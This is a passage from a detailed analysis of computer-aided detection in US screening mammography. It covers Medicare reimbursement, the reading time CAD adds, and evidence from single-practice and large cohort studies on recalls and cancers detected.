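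Digital equipment came too late to explain why CAD use began to rise. Use among older Medicare women grew more than fivefold between 2001 and 2003, when Medicare paid for CAD only on film and the scanning was as tedious as it had been in 1998. Payment is the better explanation for those two years. From 2004 onwards, payment and digital equipment both encouraged adoption, and the national figures can't show how much each contributed.

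Rao and colleagues found that in 2008 CAD was used on 81% of screening mammograms in private offices and 70% in hospitals, a gap they described as not great. Higher use in private offices would be expected if money were the main motive, since a radiologist who owns the equipment keeps the whole fee. But the gap is weak evidence about motives, because hospitals collected the technical part of the fee and so also had a financial reason to buy CAD.

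Many radiologists believed that CAD helped. Carol Lee of Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, compared it to a spell-checker. Lee, who was not using CAD at the time, told Nafziger that it would undoubtedly find some cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss, and that it was hard to imagine any practice adopting a technology only to make extra money. That belief probably made radiologists willing to use CAD once someone paid for it, but it had not been enough by itself. Chespak was already promoting CAD in 2000 as a spell-checker that could help find up to 20% more cancers, and few clinics had bought it.

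Fear of malpractice suits, a major concern in US mammography, may also have contributed to the spread of CAD. A radiologist who missed a cancer might find the reading easier to defend after using every available aid. But CAD could make the defence harder if the software had marked the cancer and the radiologist had dismissed the mark. The adoption figures do not measure either effect.

Jim Culley, marketing director at the manufacturer Hologic, told Nafziger that it was unsurprising "that reimbursement drives behavior" and that this was almost always true of medical equipment. He rejected the suggestion that Medicare had paid for something unproven, citing more than 40 peer-reviewed studies in CAD's favour. Hologic and its critic therefore agreed that payment had spread CAD but disagreed about whether it worked. On that question, the number of favourable studies matters less than how closely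 they resembled ordinary practice.

The fee may have mattered mostly when clinics were first adopting CAD, since use was still high after the fee fell. In 2015, when Medicare was paying about $7, a University of California, Davis press release published by Medical Xpress as *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool* (2015) put CAD use at over 90% of US mammograms. A clinic needs a good reason to buy a new machine and change its routine, but much less reason to keep running software it already owns.

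### The end of the separate fee

Calls to reconsider the payment began while CAD was still spreading. In an editorial published with Fenton's 2010 study, Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco urged doctors to demand evidence beyond FDA approval before adopting a new technology. Fenton and colleagues saw some hope in a 2008 law that allowed CMS to add preventive services to Medicare after its own review of the evidence. CMS had recently declined to cover virtual colonoscopy. However, Congress could still order coverage directly, as it had for CAD, and manufacturers could ask it to.

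In 2015, Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy with CAD across 625,625 digital screening mammograms. They concluded that CAD did not warrant any payment beyond the fee for the mammogram. In an accompanying editorial, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering it. Diana Miglioretti, the study's senior author, said insurers should wait for stronger evidence before they start paying for a new technology.

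Medicare no longer pays a separate fee for CAD but still covers it. The current billing codes, as listed by the insurer Aetna, describe mammography "including computer-aided detection (CAD) when performed". A clinic bills the same code whether or not it runs the software, so using CAD neither raises nor lowers its payment. The wording does not distinguish older programs from deep-learning ones, so the same code appears to cover both, with no added fee for the newer software.

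## The extra reading time

The approved procedure for using the ImageChecker was likely to slow radiologists down, because they have to go back to every marked spot after finishing the reading. Even a mammogram with no marks takes a few seconds to check. The ImageChecker's developers had suggested in 1999 that reviewing the marks would not add time, as Schwartz and colleagues recount in their timing study.

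Three studies measured the extra reading time, one in Britain and two at the same Texas cancer centre. All three involved few readers, and the large US cohort studies that tracked recalls and cancers did not record reading times.

### About 20 seconds per mammogram

Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005), in *Computer-aided detection in the United Kingdom national breast screening programme*, studied film mammograms from 6,111 women. Readers recorded a decision before and after looking at the CAD marks. They took an average of 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 seconds with it. CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader from 90.2% to 91.5%. A group of that size includes only a few dozen cancers, so a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

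Tchou and colleagues (2010), in *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography*, timed five radiologists as they read 267 digital screening mammograms during their normal work. An observer recorded how long the radiologist took to read each mammogram and then to review the CAD images. The first reading took 118 seconds on average, and reviewing the CAD images added 23 seconds, or 19%. Both times differed significantly among radiologists.

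Each calcification mark added 3.2 seconds to the review, and each mass mark added 7.3 seconds. Mass marks probably take longer because the radiologist may have to compare several images before dismissing the mark.

The extra time spent reviewing CAD results led to additional findings in five of the 267 cases. The review also made the radiologists more confident in 38 cases and less confident in 21. In roughly three-quarters of cases, it led to no new finding and did not change the radiologist's confidence.

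CAD thus added 80% to the reading time in Britain but only 19% in Texas, although the number of extra seconds was almost the same, because the radiologists in Texas took longer to read without CAD. Film is quicker to read than digital images. *Why does it take longer to read digital than film-screen screening mammograms?* (2010) estimates that radiologists take 61 to 146 seconds to reach a decision with film and 128 to 202 seconds with digital images. Handling the images on a computer explains part of the gap, but radiologists also seem to look at digital images for longer before deciding.

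Some radiologists read digital mammograms quickly too, so film is only part of the explanation. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a 2026 Norwegian study, gives 30 to 60 seconds as the usual time to read a screening examination. At that speed, another 23 seconds would add 38% to 77%. CAD's added reading time is therefore better judged in seconds than as a percentage.

### Whether radiologists ignore the marks when there are many

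Schwartz and colleagues doubted that the number of marks affected reading time in everyday work. In their own reading, a mammogram with many marks had seemed to take no longer than one with few, and they suspected that radiologists stopped paying attention to the marks once there were too many. Joshua Fenton had similarly suggested in 2015 that experienced radiologists may ignore CAD.

Schwartz and colleagues tested this without watching anyone, using the times at which ten radiologists had signed off their reports. They took the interval between one report and the next as the reading time for the second mammogram. They used only weekend sessions, counting the weekend from 3 p.m. on Friday, when a radiologist usually worked alone and could go home after finishing the screening mammograms. They also dropped the first report of each day and any unusually long interval, which probably included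 an interruption. This left 1,832 mammograms.

They then estimated how reading time changed with the number of marks, adjusting for the number of images, BI-RADS category and breast density. Each additional mark lengthened the typical radiologist's reading by 4.35% (95% confidence interval 2.80% to 5.92%). The effect varied between radiologists, with an estimated range of 1.74% to 7.03% for 95% of them. Each additional image lengthened the reading by 8.71%, so two marks added about as much time as one image.

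The percentage increases compound with each mark. If a mammogram with no marks takes 120 seconds to read, one mark adds about 5 seconds, the average of 2.8 marks adds about 15 seconds, and ten marks add a little over a minute.

Schwartz and colleagues hypothesized that radiologists would give up on the marks when there were many, in which case reading time would rise with the first few marks and then level off. They added a term to their model that could detect such a curve, but it was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the data did not support their hypothesis. The evidence is weaker for heavily marked mammograms, because three-quarters of the mammograms had four marks or fewer. Radiologists might still give up at eight or ten marks without the study detecting it.

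An earlier analysis of the same data found no significant link between marks and time. It tested each radiologist separately, which left fewer than 200 mammograms per test on average. The later model combined all ten radiologists, so it was much more likely to detect a small effect. Its result reasonably corrects the earlier one, but the change also shows how easily a study of this size can miss a delay of a few seconds per mark.

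### What could distort the timings

An observer timed the radiologists in the Texas study and recorded their confidence, which may have led them to check each mark more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. They also had to stop between the two readings. Both would tend to exaggerate the time CAD adds in ordinary practice, although the pause is close to what FDA's approved procedure requires. A radiologist who saved time by merging the two steps would be using CAD in a way the agency had not approved.

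The 118 seconds recorded before CAD may be shorter than a true unaided reading, because the radiologists knew that the marks were coming and may have searched less thoroughly than they would have without the software. If so, CAD would add less than 23 seconds overall. Timing the same radiologists in separate sessions with and without CAD would settle the question.

Schwartz and colleagues avoided the effects of an observer but introduced another difficulty. A breast with many confusing shadows attracts more marks and also takes longer to read, with or without CAD. Tchou and colleagues found that radiologists spent longer on heavily marked mammograms even before they saw the marks, so the marks could not have caused that extra time. Some of the 4.35% per mark is therefore probably due to difficult images, and adjusting for breast density and BI-RADS category can remove only part of it.

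The adjustment for BI-RADS category might also hide some of CAD's effect. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of a mark, the report takes longer to complete, but the model counts that time as an effect of the recall, not the mark. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the published results are not enough to tell which is larger.

Schwartz and colleagues also had no mammograms read without CAD, so they could only compare mammograms with many marks to those with few. Their study therefore can't show how long it takes to open the CAD images. Combining the two Texas studies gives a rough estimate. Schwartz and colleagues counted an average of 1.37 calcification marks and 1.39 mass marks per mammogram. At 3.2 seconds per calcification mark and 7.3 seconds per mass mark, those marks would take about 14.5 of the 23 seconds, leaving 8 or 9 seconds for opening and scanning the CAD images.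 This assumes that the mammograms in the earlier study had about as many marks. If the estimate is right, software that made no false marks would still have added some reading time to every case.

The two Texas studies also shared three authors, so they are less independent than studies from different hospitals would be. The British study is the most useful check on them because it used film instead of digital images and had much faster readers, yet CAD still added 20 seconds. The evidence supports the conclusion that CAD, used as approved, added time, and 15 to 25 seconds per mammogram is a reasonable estimate. There is too little evidence to tell how much the delay varied between clinics.

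### What the seconds add up to

At an extra 23 seconds each, 1,000 screening mammograms take a radiologist about 6.4 more hours to read with CAD. Someone who reads 2,000 a year would spend about 13 extra hours. That is less than two working days, which may be why radiologists found the delay hard to notice.

The FDA estimated around 2015 that US facilities performed 38.8 million mammograms a year. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, about 80% of mammograms were for screening, and by 2012 radiologists were reading 83% of screening mammograms digitally with CAD. If those shares held nationwide, radiologists would do 25.8 million CAD readings a year. At 23 seconds each, these would take about 165,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 90 radiologists at 1,800 hours a year.

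The table shows how the total changes with the timing study used.

| Basis for the estimate | Extra seconds per screen | Extra hours per 1,000 screens | Extra hours per year nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, 2.8 marks on a 120-second reading, excluding the time to open the CAD images | 15 | 4.2 | 107,000 |
| Khoo and colleagues | 20 | 5.6 | 143,000 |
| Tchou and colleagues | 23 | 6.4 | 165,000 |

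These estimates are only illustrative, because they apply times from a few readers to every radiologist in the country and combine figures from different years. The 83% is probably a little low. Schwartz and colleagues cite repeated surveys of 400 mammography sites in which just over 90% were using CAD for screening in 2007, 2011 and 2016, although a site that uses CAD may not use it on every mammogram.

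Using a more recent count of mammograms would raise the total without making it more accurate. FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* (2025) lists 43.1 million mammography procedures a year, which would raise the estimate from 165,000 hours to about 183,000. But facilities report their numbers only once every three years, when they renew their accreditation. The 23 seconds also came from standard digital mammograms, and by March 2025, 92% of facilities had tomosynthesis equipment. The calculation fits the years around 2012 to 2015, when standard digital mammography with CAD was most common.

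### Marks on request and marks during the reading

Much of the extra time comes from radiologists going through the mammogram a second time to check the software's marks. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this second reading.

One approach is to hide every mark until the reader asks about a particular spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports a 2010 experiment that used the ImageChecker's results this way. When a reader clicked on a suspicious area that CAD had marked, the workstation showed a coloured outline and a score for how likely the area was to be cancer. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had learned to read mammograms each read 120 cases twice, once with this system and once without. Forty of the cases had a cancerous mass that the original readers had missed.

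Average reading time was 84.7 seconds without CAD and 85.9 seconds with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the four radiologists alone, it rose significantly, from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds. Most of that increase came from one radiologist, whose average went from 57.8 to 70.8 seconds. Showing marks on request may therefore add some reading time, but the 2.8-second increase is about an eighth of the delay that Tchou and colleagues measured.

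The saving makes sense because the readers never saw many of the false marks. On average, the radiologists left 305 of the 546 unopened. The readers also became better at finding the missed cancers. At low false-positive rates, their average sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, though the radiologists' gain was smaller, from 24.9% to 29.3%.

The researchers acknowledged that hiding the marks has a serious drawback. Radiologists won't click on a cancer they haven't noticed, so they won't see the software's mark for it. Showing marks on request helps with cancers that radiologists see and dismiss, but the FDA approved CAD to catch the ones they overlook. Part of the time saved comes from no longer using CAD for that purpose.

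The other approach is to display the marks from the start, so that the radiologist reads only once. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested this with tomosynthesis in *Decrease in interpretation time for both novice and experienced readers*. Four radiologists, two experienced and two novices, read 100 cases in two sessions at least two months apart. With CAD, the average time per case fell 14%, from 72.1 to 62.0 seconds. The AUC was nearly identical, at 0.778 with CAD and 0.776 without, so reading faster did not appear to make the radiologists less accurate.

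CAD has more opportunity to save time in tomosynthesis because the radiologist has to scroll through a stack of thin slices for each view, and a mark can lead straight to a suspicious slice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites reading-time savings of 23% to 29% in other tomosynthesis studies. One of the systems it describes copies suspicious areas from individual slices onto a single flat image, which the radiologist can check first.

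It is uncertain whether these savings would carry over to routine screening. Seventy of the 100 cases in Chae and colleagues' study had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 screening mammograms. Following the marks is worthwhile when they usually lead to a cancer, but in routine screening nearly all of them fall on normal tissue. Showing the marks first could also make the radiologist look less carefully at unmarked parts of the breast, which reading the mammogram before seeing the marks was meant to prevent.

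### Timings with newer AI software

The best recent comparison for a single reader, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found no clear change in reading time. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They averaged 29.4 seconds per case on their own and 30.8 seconds with a deep-learning system called Transpara, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% with Transpara, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

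The researchers also tracked the radiologists' eyes, which helps explain how detection could improve in the same amount of time. With AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the area around the cancer instead of 4.4. They did not reach that area any sooner. The software seems to have changed where they looked more than how long they looked. That helps when the software has marked the cancer, but spending less time on the rest of the breast could be harmful when it has not.

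In a 2025 study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI cut consultants' average reading time from 81.0 to 70.2 seconds and junior residents' from 70.0 to 50.1. Readers saved more time on cases without cancer (18.0 seconds) than on cases with it (11.1 seconds). Since nearly all women in screening are free of cancer, the average saving in screening could be larger than in the study if the software makes few false marks.

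*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in routine screening in Germany spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations that AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers could record times only for radiologists using the AI system, so there are no unaided reading times for comparison. The 28-second gap can't be taken as time that the AI saved, because a mammogram that software confidently tags as normal is probably easy for a radiologist to read anyway.

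## Recalls and cancers found in single-practice studies

The extra reading time is justified if CAD helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed, and the first clinical results suggested that it did. Timothy Freer, who directed a breast centre in Plano, Texas, told a radiology meeting in Chicago in late 2000 that CAD had raised his centre's cancer detection by 20%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer said no other new method had done that in a single step. Congress voted for the Medicare payment that December.

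### Two decisions on the same mammogram

Freer and Ulissey published a sequential-reading study in 2001, in which the radiologist recorded a decision, then saw the CAD marks and recorded a second decision. They screened 12,860 women over a year. Before looking at the marks, they had found 41 cancers and recalled 6.5% of the women. After they looked at the marks, the totals rose to 49 cancers and 7.7% of the women recalled.

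According to *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, Freer said in Chicago that CAD had not unduly raised recalls. Recalls did rise by nearly a fifth, about the same proportion as the cancers found. Roughly 155 more women were recalled and 8 more cancers were found, or about 19 additional recalls for each additional cancer. Many radiologists would accept that trade-off. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a 2019 review, still gave "up to 20%" as the improvement in detection.

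Later sequential studies found smaller gains. In the largest, Morton, Whaley and colleagues (2006), in *Screening mammograms*, radiologists interpreted 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women.

| | Before the marks | Added after the marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,101 (9.84%) | 199 | 2,300 (10.77%) |
| Biopsies | 256 | 21 | 277 |
| Cancers | 105 | 8 | 113 |

With CAD, the number of cancers detected rose by 7.6% and recalls rose by 9.5%. The added recalls were only slightly less likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, at 4% compared with 5% before. Of the added biopsies, 38% found cancer, compared with 41% before. On these figures, CAD led radiologists to recall more women of much the same kind as those they were already recalling.

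At a university hospital, Birdwell, Bandodkar and Ikeda (2005) screened 8,682 women. The marks led radiologists to 2 cancers beyond the 27 they had already found, a gain of 7%, and increased the number of findings recalled for more tests by about 8%. In a study of 5,016 mammograms by Ko, Nicholas and Mendel (2006), the recall rate rose from 12% to 14% and cancer detection rose by at least 4.7%. The British study by Khoo and colleagues, whose timings were described earlier, also used this design and found that detection rose by little more than 1%.

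These differences may be partly due to chance, because the studies found so few added cancers. If the true average is 8, chance alone will often produce 4 or 13. Given this uncertainty, Freer and Ulissey's gain could have been from about 8% to 38%, and Morton and colleagues' from 3% to 15%. These ranges overlap, so the two studies are compatible with the same underlying effect.

In a sequential study, the same radiologist judges the same mammogram twice, so differences between women, radiologists and years cannot create a false effect. Researchers can also attribute each added recall and each added cancer to the marks. A sequential study can therefore produce a clear result from 10,000 or 20,000 mammograms, while a comparison of separate groups needs hundreds of thousands.

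### What a second decision cannot show

Radiologists who use CAD as approved can only add recalls, so the worst possible detection result in a sequential study is no additional cancers found, however badly the software performs.

Morton and colleagues' results show why the rule against dropping planned recalls matters. CAD marked 86 of the 113 cancers. If those included all 8 found because of the marks, CAD marked only 78 of the 105 that radiologists found on their own. A radiologist who took the absence of a mark as reassurance could have missed some of the other 27. In Ciatto and colleagues' experiment, readers reported unmarked cancers much less often when they had CAD, which suggests that this risk is real. Sequential studies guard against it by having radiologists record their first decision before they see the marks, which radiologists in ordinary practice need not do.

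A more difficult problem is that radiologists may search less carefully at first because they know CAD marks are coming. Their first decision would then not represent how they read without CAD, as it is meant to, and CAD would get credit for cancers that an ordinary reading would have caught.

Suppose that a radiologist working without CAD would find 80 of 100 cancers but, knowing that CAD marks will follow, finds 76 before seeing them and 6 more afterward. The study reports a gain of 8%, from 76 to 82, although the real gain is 2.5%, from 80 to 82. If the radiologist had found only 72 before seeing the marks and 6 more afterward, the study would again report a gain of 8%, although the total of 78 would be 2 fewer than without CAD.

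The bias could also lower CAD's measured benefit. Radiologists who know that colleagues will read the results may search harder than usual at first, to avoid the embarrassment of missing cancers that the software marks, and this would leave less for CAD to add. To discourage a careless first look, researchers can withhold the marks on a small share of cases, as a British group has done, so that readers can't count on having them.

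The best direct test comes from scans other than mammograms. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* compared the first look in a sequential reading with a reading in a separate session without CAD. Nineteen readers examined CT scans of the colon from 100 patients. They detected 48.7% of the patients with polyps on the first look, 46.6% in the separate session and 52.1% with CAD. The measured gain from CAD was therefore 3.4 percentage points in the sequential design and 5.5 with separate sessions. A smaller experiment with chest X-rays also showed little difference between the designs.

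That is limited evidence against the suspicion that readers put less effort into the first look. Radiologists working through a day's screening mammograms have more reason to save effort than volunteers in a reading experiment, who have no waiting list to clear and know that someone will score every answer.

A second look at the images may also help by itself. In most CAD studies, the reading with marks comes last, so the radiologist gets a second look as well as the software's advice. The experiment by Ciatto and colleagues has the same weakness. All 19 radiologists recalled more women with CAD, and recalls in readings of cancer-free cases rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Because no group read the films twice without CAD, the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the marks.

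A study that stops at the biopsy results doesn't count cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. Morton and colleagues report that radiologists detected 105 of 113 cancers (92.9%) before seeing the software's marks, but this is their share of the cancers found at screening, not their sensitivity. If doctors had diagnosed cancer in another 20 of the women over the following year, sensitivity would have been 79% before the marks and 85% after them. Leaving out those women wouldn't change the 7.6% gain in cancers detected, but it would make the radiologists look far better than they were and hide how many cancers were missed even with the marks. Ko and colleagues did check for missed cancers, and found that CAD raised sensitivity by at least 4%.

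### Comparing years and groups of readings

The other way to measure CAD is to compare mammograms read with it to different mammograms read without it. The results then include the effects on patients when radiologists look less carefully at first or drop a recall because CAD made no mark. However, the two groups of mammograms can differ in ways other than the use of CAD.

David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh (2004) made the first large comparison of this kind. Twenty-four radiologists read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They recalled 11.39% of women without CAD and 11.40% with it. They found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it, a relative increase of 1.7%.

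The Pittsburgh result is weaker than the contradiction of Freer and Ulissey that many readers took it to be. The 95% confidence interval for the change in cancer detection ran from an 11% loss to a 19% gain, and the interval for recalls ran from an 11% fall to an 11% rise. Morton and colleagues' increases of 7.6% in cancers and 9.5% in recalls both fall within these intervals. The Pittsburgh study showed that CAD had not greatly changed detection or recalls at the practice, but it could not rule out a modest effect.

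Gur and colleagues also reported separate results for the seven radiologists who had each read more than 8,000 screening mammograms over three years. Their detection rate fell by 3.2% with CAD, which could easily be chance. Feig, Sickles and colleagues (2004) replied in a letter to the journal that the other 17 radiologists, who read fewer mammograms, found nearly 20% more cancers with CAD, the same increase as in Plano. Michael Linver, who co-wrote the letter, concluded that CAD was more valuable to radiologists who read fewer mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD boost in spotting cancers shows variation* (2005). He added that such radiologists were reading a growing share of American mammograms.

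The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. For the 17 radiologists, detection rose from 3.05 to 3.65 per 1,000 and recalls from 10.5% to 12.0%. The published rates imply that they read about 12,000 mammograms without CAD and found some 36 cancers, then read about 22,000 with it and found some 80. With so few cancers, the 95% interval for the relative gain in detection runs from roughly −20% to +75%. Splitting a study into subgroups after the results are known also makes it easier to find one that fits the idea. The rates also imply that these radiologists did about a fifth of the readings without CAD but more than a third of those with it. The mix of readers therefore changed along with the software, which further weakens the comparison.

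Tommy Cupples and colleagues (2005) compared a regional programme in South Carolina before and after it introduced CAD, and their results were much more favourable. Detection rose by 16.1% and recalls by about 8%. Diagnostic Imaging reported that they found 164% more invasive cancers of 1 cm or less and that the average age at diagnosis fell by 5.3 years. Ridley's *CAD boosts outcomes in regional screening program* (2005) reported that the changes in stage and age were statistically significant.

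The 16.1% increase is based on 29 cancers in 7,872 mammograms before CAD and 83 in 19,402 with it, and a difference of that size could well be chance. The five-year fall in average age at diagnosis is harder to explain as an effect of CAD, because the software can bring a diagnosis forward only by the interval between screenings, usually a year or two, and most of the cancers would have been found without it. Younger women may have made up more of those screened in the second period, or the few women diagnosed in the first may have been unusually old. Whatever caused the fall in age could also have affected the size and number of the cancers.

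Matthew Gromet's 2008 study of a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, is the largest of these single-practice studies, with 231,221 film mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when the practice changed to a single reader with CAD. Gromet compared the first of the two readers with the later single reader, and the same nine radiologists read in both periods. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports the results.

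| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers, no CAD | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Single reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

The radiologists found only 2% more cancers in the CAD period, although their sensitivity rose by nine points, because sensitivity also depends on how many missed cancers are discovered. Dividing the cancer detection rate by the sensitivity gives 5.06 known cancers per 1,000 in the first period and 4.65 in the CAD period. In the first period, a second radiologist checked the same mammograms and found another 0.34 cancers per 1,000, which all counted as misses by the first reader. No second radiologist checked the mammograms in the CAD period, so the same kind of miss would count only if the woman was diagnosed before her next screening.

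If those 0.34 are left out, the first reader's sensitivity rises to about 87%, and CAD's advantage shrinks from nine percentage points to three. This understates the advantage, because some of those cancers would have surfaced within the year, so a fair figure is between three and nine points. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a 2012 systematic review, rated Gromet's study as low quality.

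Levman (2013) argued in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that comparisons of sensitivity can also be unfair to CAD, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks at one screening and finds at the next never counts as a miss. In Levman's example, CAD helps a centre find 12.5% more cancers, all of which would otherwise have been found at the next screening, yet measured sensitivity rises only from 80% to 81.8%. If those cancers had counted as misses before CAD was introduced, the initial sensitivity would have been 72.7%. The arithmetic is correct and is a good reason to compare cancers found as well as sensitivity, but it is not evidence that CAD found any such cancers. The argument does not affect the results of Gur and Cupples, who compared detection rates.

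Gromet's high-volume radiologists read an average of 9,531 mammograms a year, and Gromet thought CAD was especially effective for experienced readers. Linver had concluded nearly the opposite from the Pittsburgh study. Neither study was designed to determine how a reader's experience affects the benefit of CAD.

None of these practices assigned mammograms to CAD at random. Gromet told Yee that a randomised trial would be ethically difficult if one group had a single reader without CAD, although single reading without CAD had been normal in America a few years earlier. A large British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, was randomised, but it compared CAD with a second radiologist.

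### Why the pooled results disagree

Set side by side, the studies divide fairly well by design, with Cupples as the exception.

| Study | Comparison | Mammograms | Change in recalls | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | Before and after the marks | 12,860 | +19% | +20% |
| Birdwell, Bandodkar and Ikeda | Before and after the marks | 8,682 | about +8% | +7% |
| Ko and colleagues | Before and after the marks | 5,016 | about +17% | at least +5% |
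| Morton and colleagues | Before and after the marks | 21,349 | +9.5% | +8% |
| Gur and colleagues | Separate readings | 115,571 | 0% | +2% |
| Cupples and colleagues | Separate periods | 27,274 | about +8% | +16% |
| Gromet | Separate periods | 231,221 | +4% | +2% |

Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, combined ten studies that compared single reading with and without CAD. The pooled odds ratio for cancer detection had a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.13, where 1 means no change, so CAD had no significant effect. For recalls the interval was 1.09 to 1.12, a clear increase of about 10%. They warned that the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies, as the table shows. They concluded that the evidence for using a second radiologist was better than the evidence for CAD.

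The pooled finding of more recalls and no more cancers partly reflects how much easier recalls are to count. The interval for cancer detection allows for a gain of 13%. The pooled analysis also combines study designs that measure different things. Adding up the cancers from Freer and Ulissey, Birdwell and colleagues, and Morton and colleagues gives a rise from 173 to 191, or 10%. Averaging the results of Gur, Cupples and Gromet, with more weight on the studies that had more cancers, gives a rise of about 3%, with a 95% interval from −7% to +14%. Even with 374,000 mammograms, those three studies are too imprecise to distinguish a 10% gain from no gain.

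Some CAD researchers would exclude comparisons between periods from meta-analyses, because a rise in detection may fade after the first round of screening. Excluding them would remove a source of error but leave only studies that can't show a drop in detection.

Noble and colleagues (2009), at the non-profit ECRI Institute, estimated the effect of CAD using five studies, with 51,162 women, that reported the recalls and cancers it added. For every 100,000 women screened, CAD led to 50 more cancer diagnoses (95% confidence interval 30 to 80) and, among healthy women, 1,190 more recalls and 80 more biopsies. Of the women whom radiologists recalled because of CAD, 96% did not have cancer.

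Noble and colleagues' estimate amounts to one more cancer for every 24 healthy women recalled, nearly the same ratio as in Morton and colleagues' study. It is probably the best summary of what radiologists do when they follow the approved procedure and record both decisions. It is based on the assumption that the first decision was as good as a reading without CAD would have been. None of the seven studies in the review reported outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as whether the women lived longer.

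## Recalls, biopsies and cancers in the large US cohorts

The single-practice studies had few cancers, and many tracked outcomes only as far as biopsy results. Four later studies pooled records from many ordinary American facilities and used cancer registries to find cancers diagnosed after a negative mammogram. Joshua Fenton led the first three (2007, 2011 and 2013), which used mostly film mammograms. Constance Lehman led the fourth (2015), which used digital mammograms. None of the four assigned CAD at random.

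### Seven facilities before and after CAD

Fenton and colleagues' 2007 study covered 429,345 screening mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven facilities adopted CAD in those years, all using the ImageChecker, and used it for 18 months on average. The researchers could therefore compare these facilities' results with CAD to their own earlier results and to those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

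| | 36 facilities without CAD | Seven facilities before CAD | Seven facilities with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| of which invasive | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| of which DCIS | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
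| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

At the seven facilities, recalls rose by 31% and biopsies by 20%, far more than chance would produce. The cancer detection rate hardly changed. But only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, and radiologists found about 131 of those cancers, so the 95% interval for the change in detection runs from roughly a 17% loss to a 24% gain. The study therefore provides strong evidence about recalls but only weak evidence about whether CAD changes the number of cancers found. Fenton and colleagues estimated that a firm answer on sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

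The seven facilities that adopted CAD started with a lower recall rate than the others, so some of the increase might have happened without CAD, because unusual results tend to drift back towards the average. That can't explain the whole rise, because their recall rate rose well above the 11.2% at the facilities without CAD.

The researchers also adjusted for the women's age, breast density and time since their last mammogram, the radiologists' experience and reading volume, and several features of the facilities. After adjustment, the odds that a radiologist would read a healthy woman's mammogram as negative were 32% lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.72). At a facility with the original specificity of 90.2%, this would lower specificity to about 86%, a slightly larger increase in false alarms than before adjustment.

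DCIS also rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers after the seven facilities adopted CAD, a shift that only just reached statistical significance. With CAD, they found about 49 cases of DCIS and 82 invasive cancers, compared with about 36 and 93 expected at their earlier detection rates. Neither the rise in DCIS nor the fall in invasive cancers was significant by itself.

Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, saw a clear benefit in this shift. In *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007), he called it "downstaging" and said that most DCIS found by mammography would progress to invasive disease. Fenton replied that many of these lesions might grow too slowly for a doctor ever to diagnose them, and that regular mammography might catch others at an early invasive stage without CAD. A higher share of DCIS does not show who is right. If CAD caught future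 invasive cancers while they were still DCIS, invasive cancers should become rarer in later years, but 18 months is a short time to see that.

### A larger study of film mammograms

For their 2011 study, Fenton and colleagues again used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, this time covering more facilities and more years. They analysed over 1.6 million film mammograms taken from 1998 to 2006 from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. Of the 7,722 women diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening, 1,013 had been screened with CAD, according to NEJM Clinician, more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

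The recall rate rose much less in the *JNCI* study than in the 2007 study, where it rose 3.1 percentage points at the seven facilities that adopted CAD. According to Health Imaging, the rate in the *JNCI* study rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that adopted CAD, and fell from 9.3% in 1998–2002 to 9.1% in 2003–2006 at facilities that never did. If the adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend, CAD added about 0.7 percentage points.

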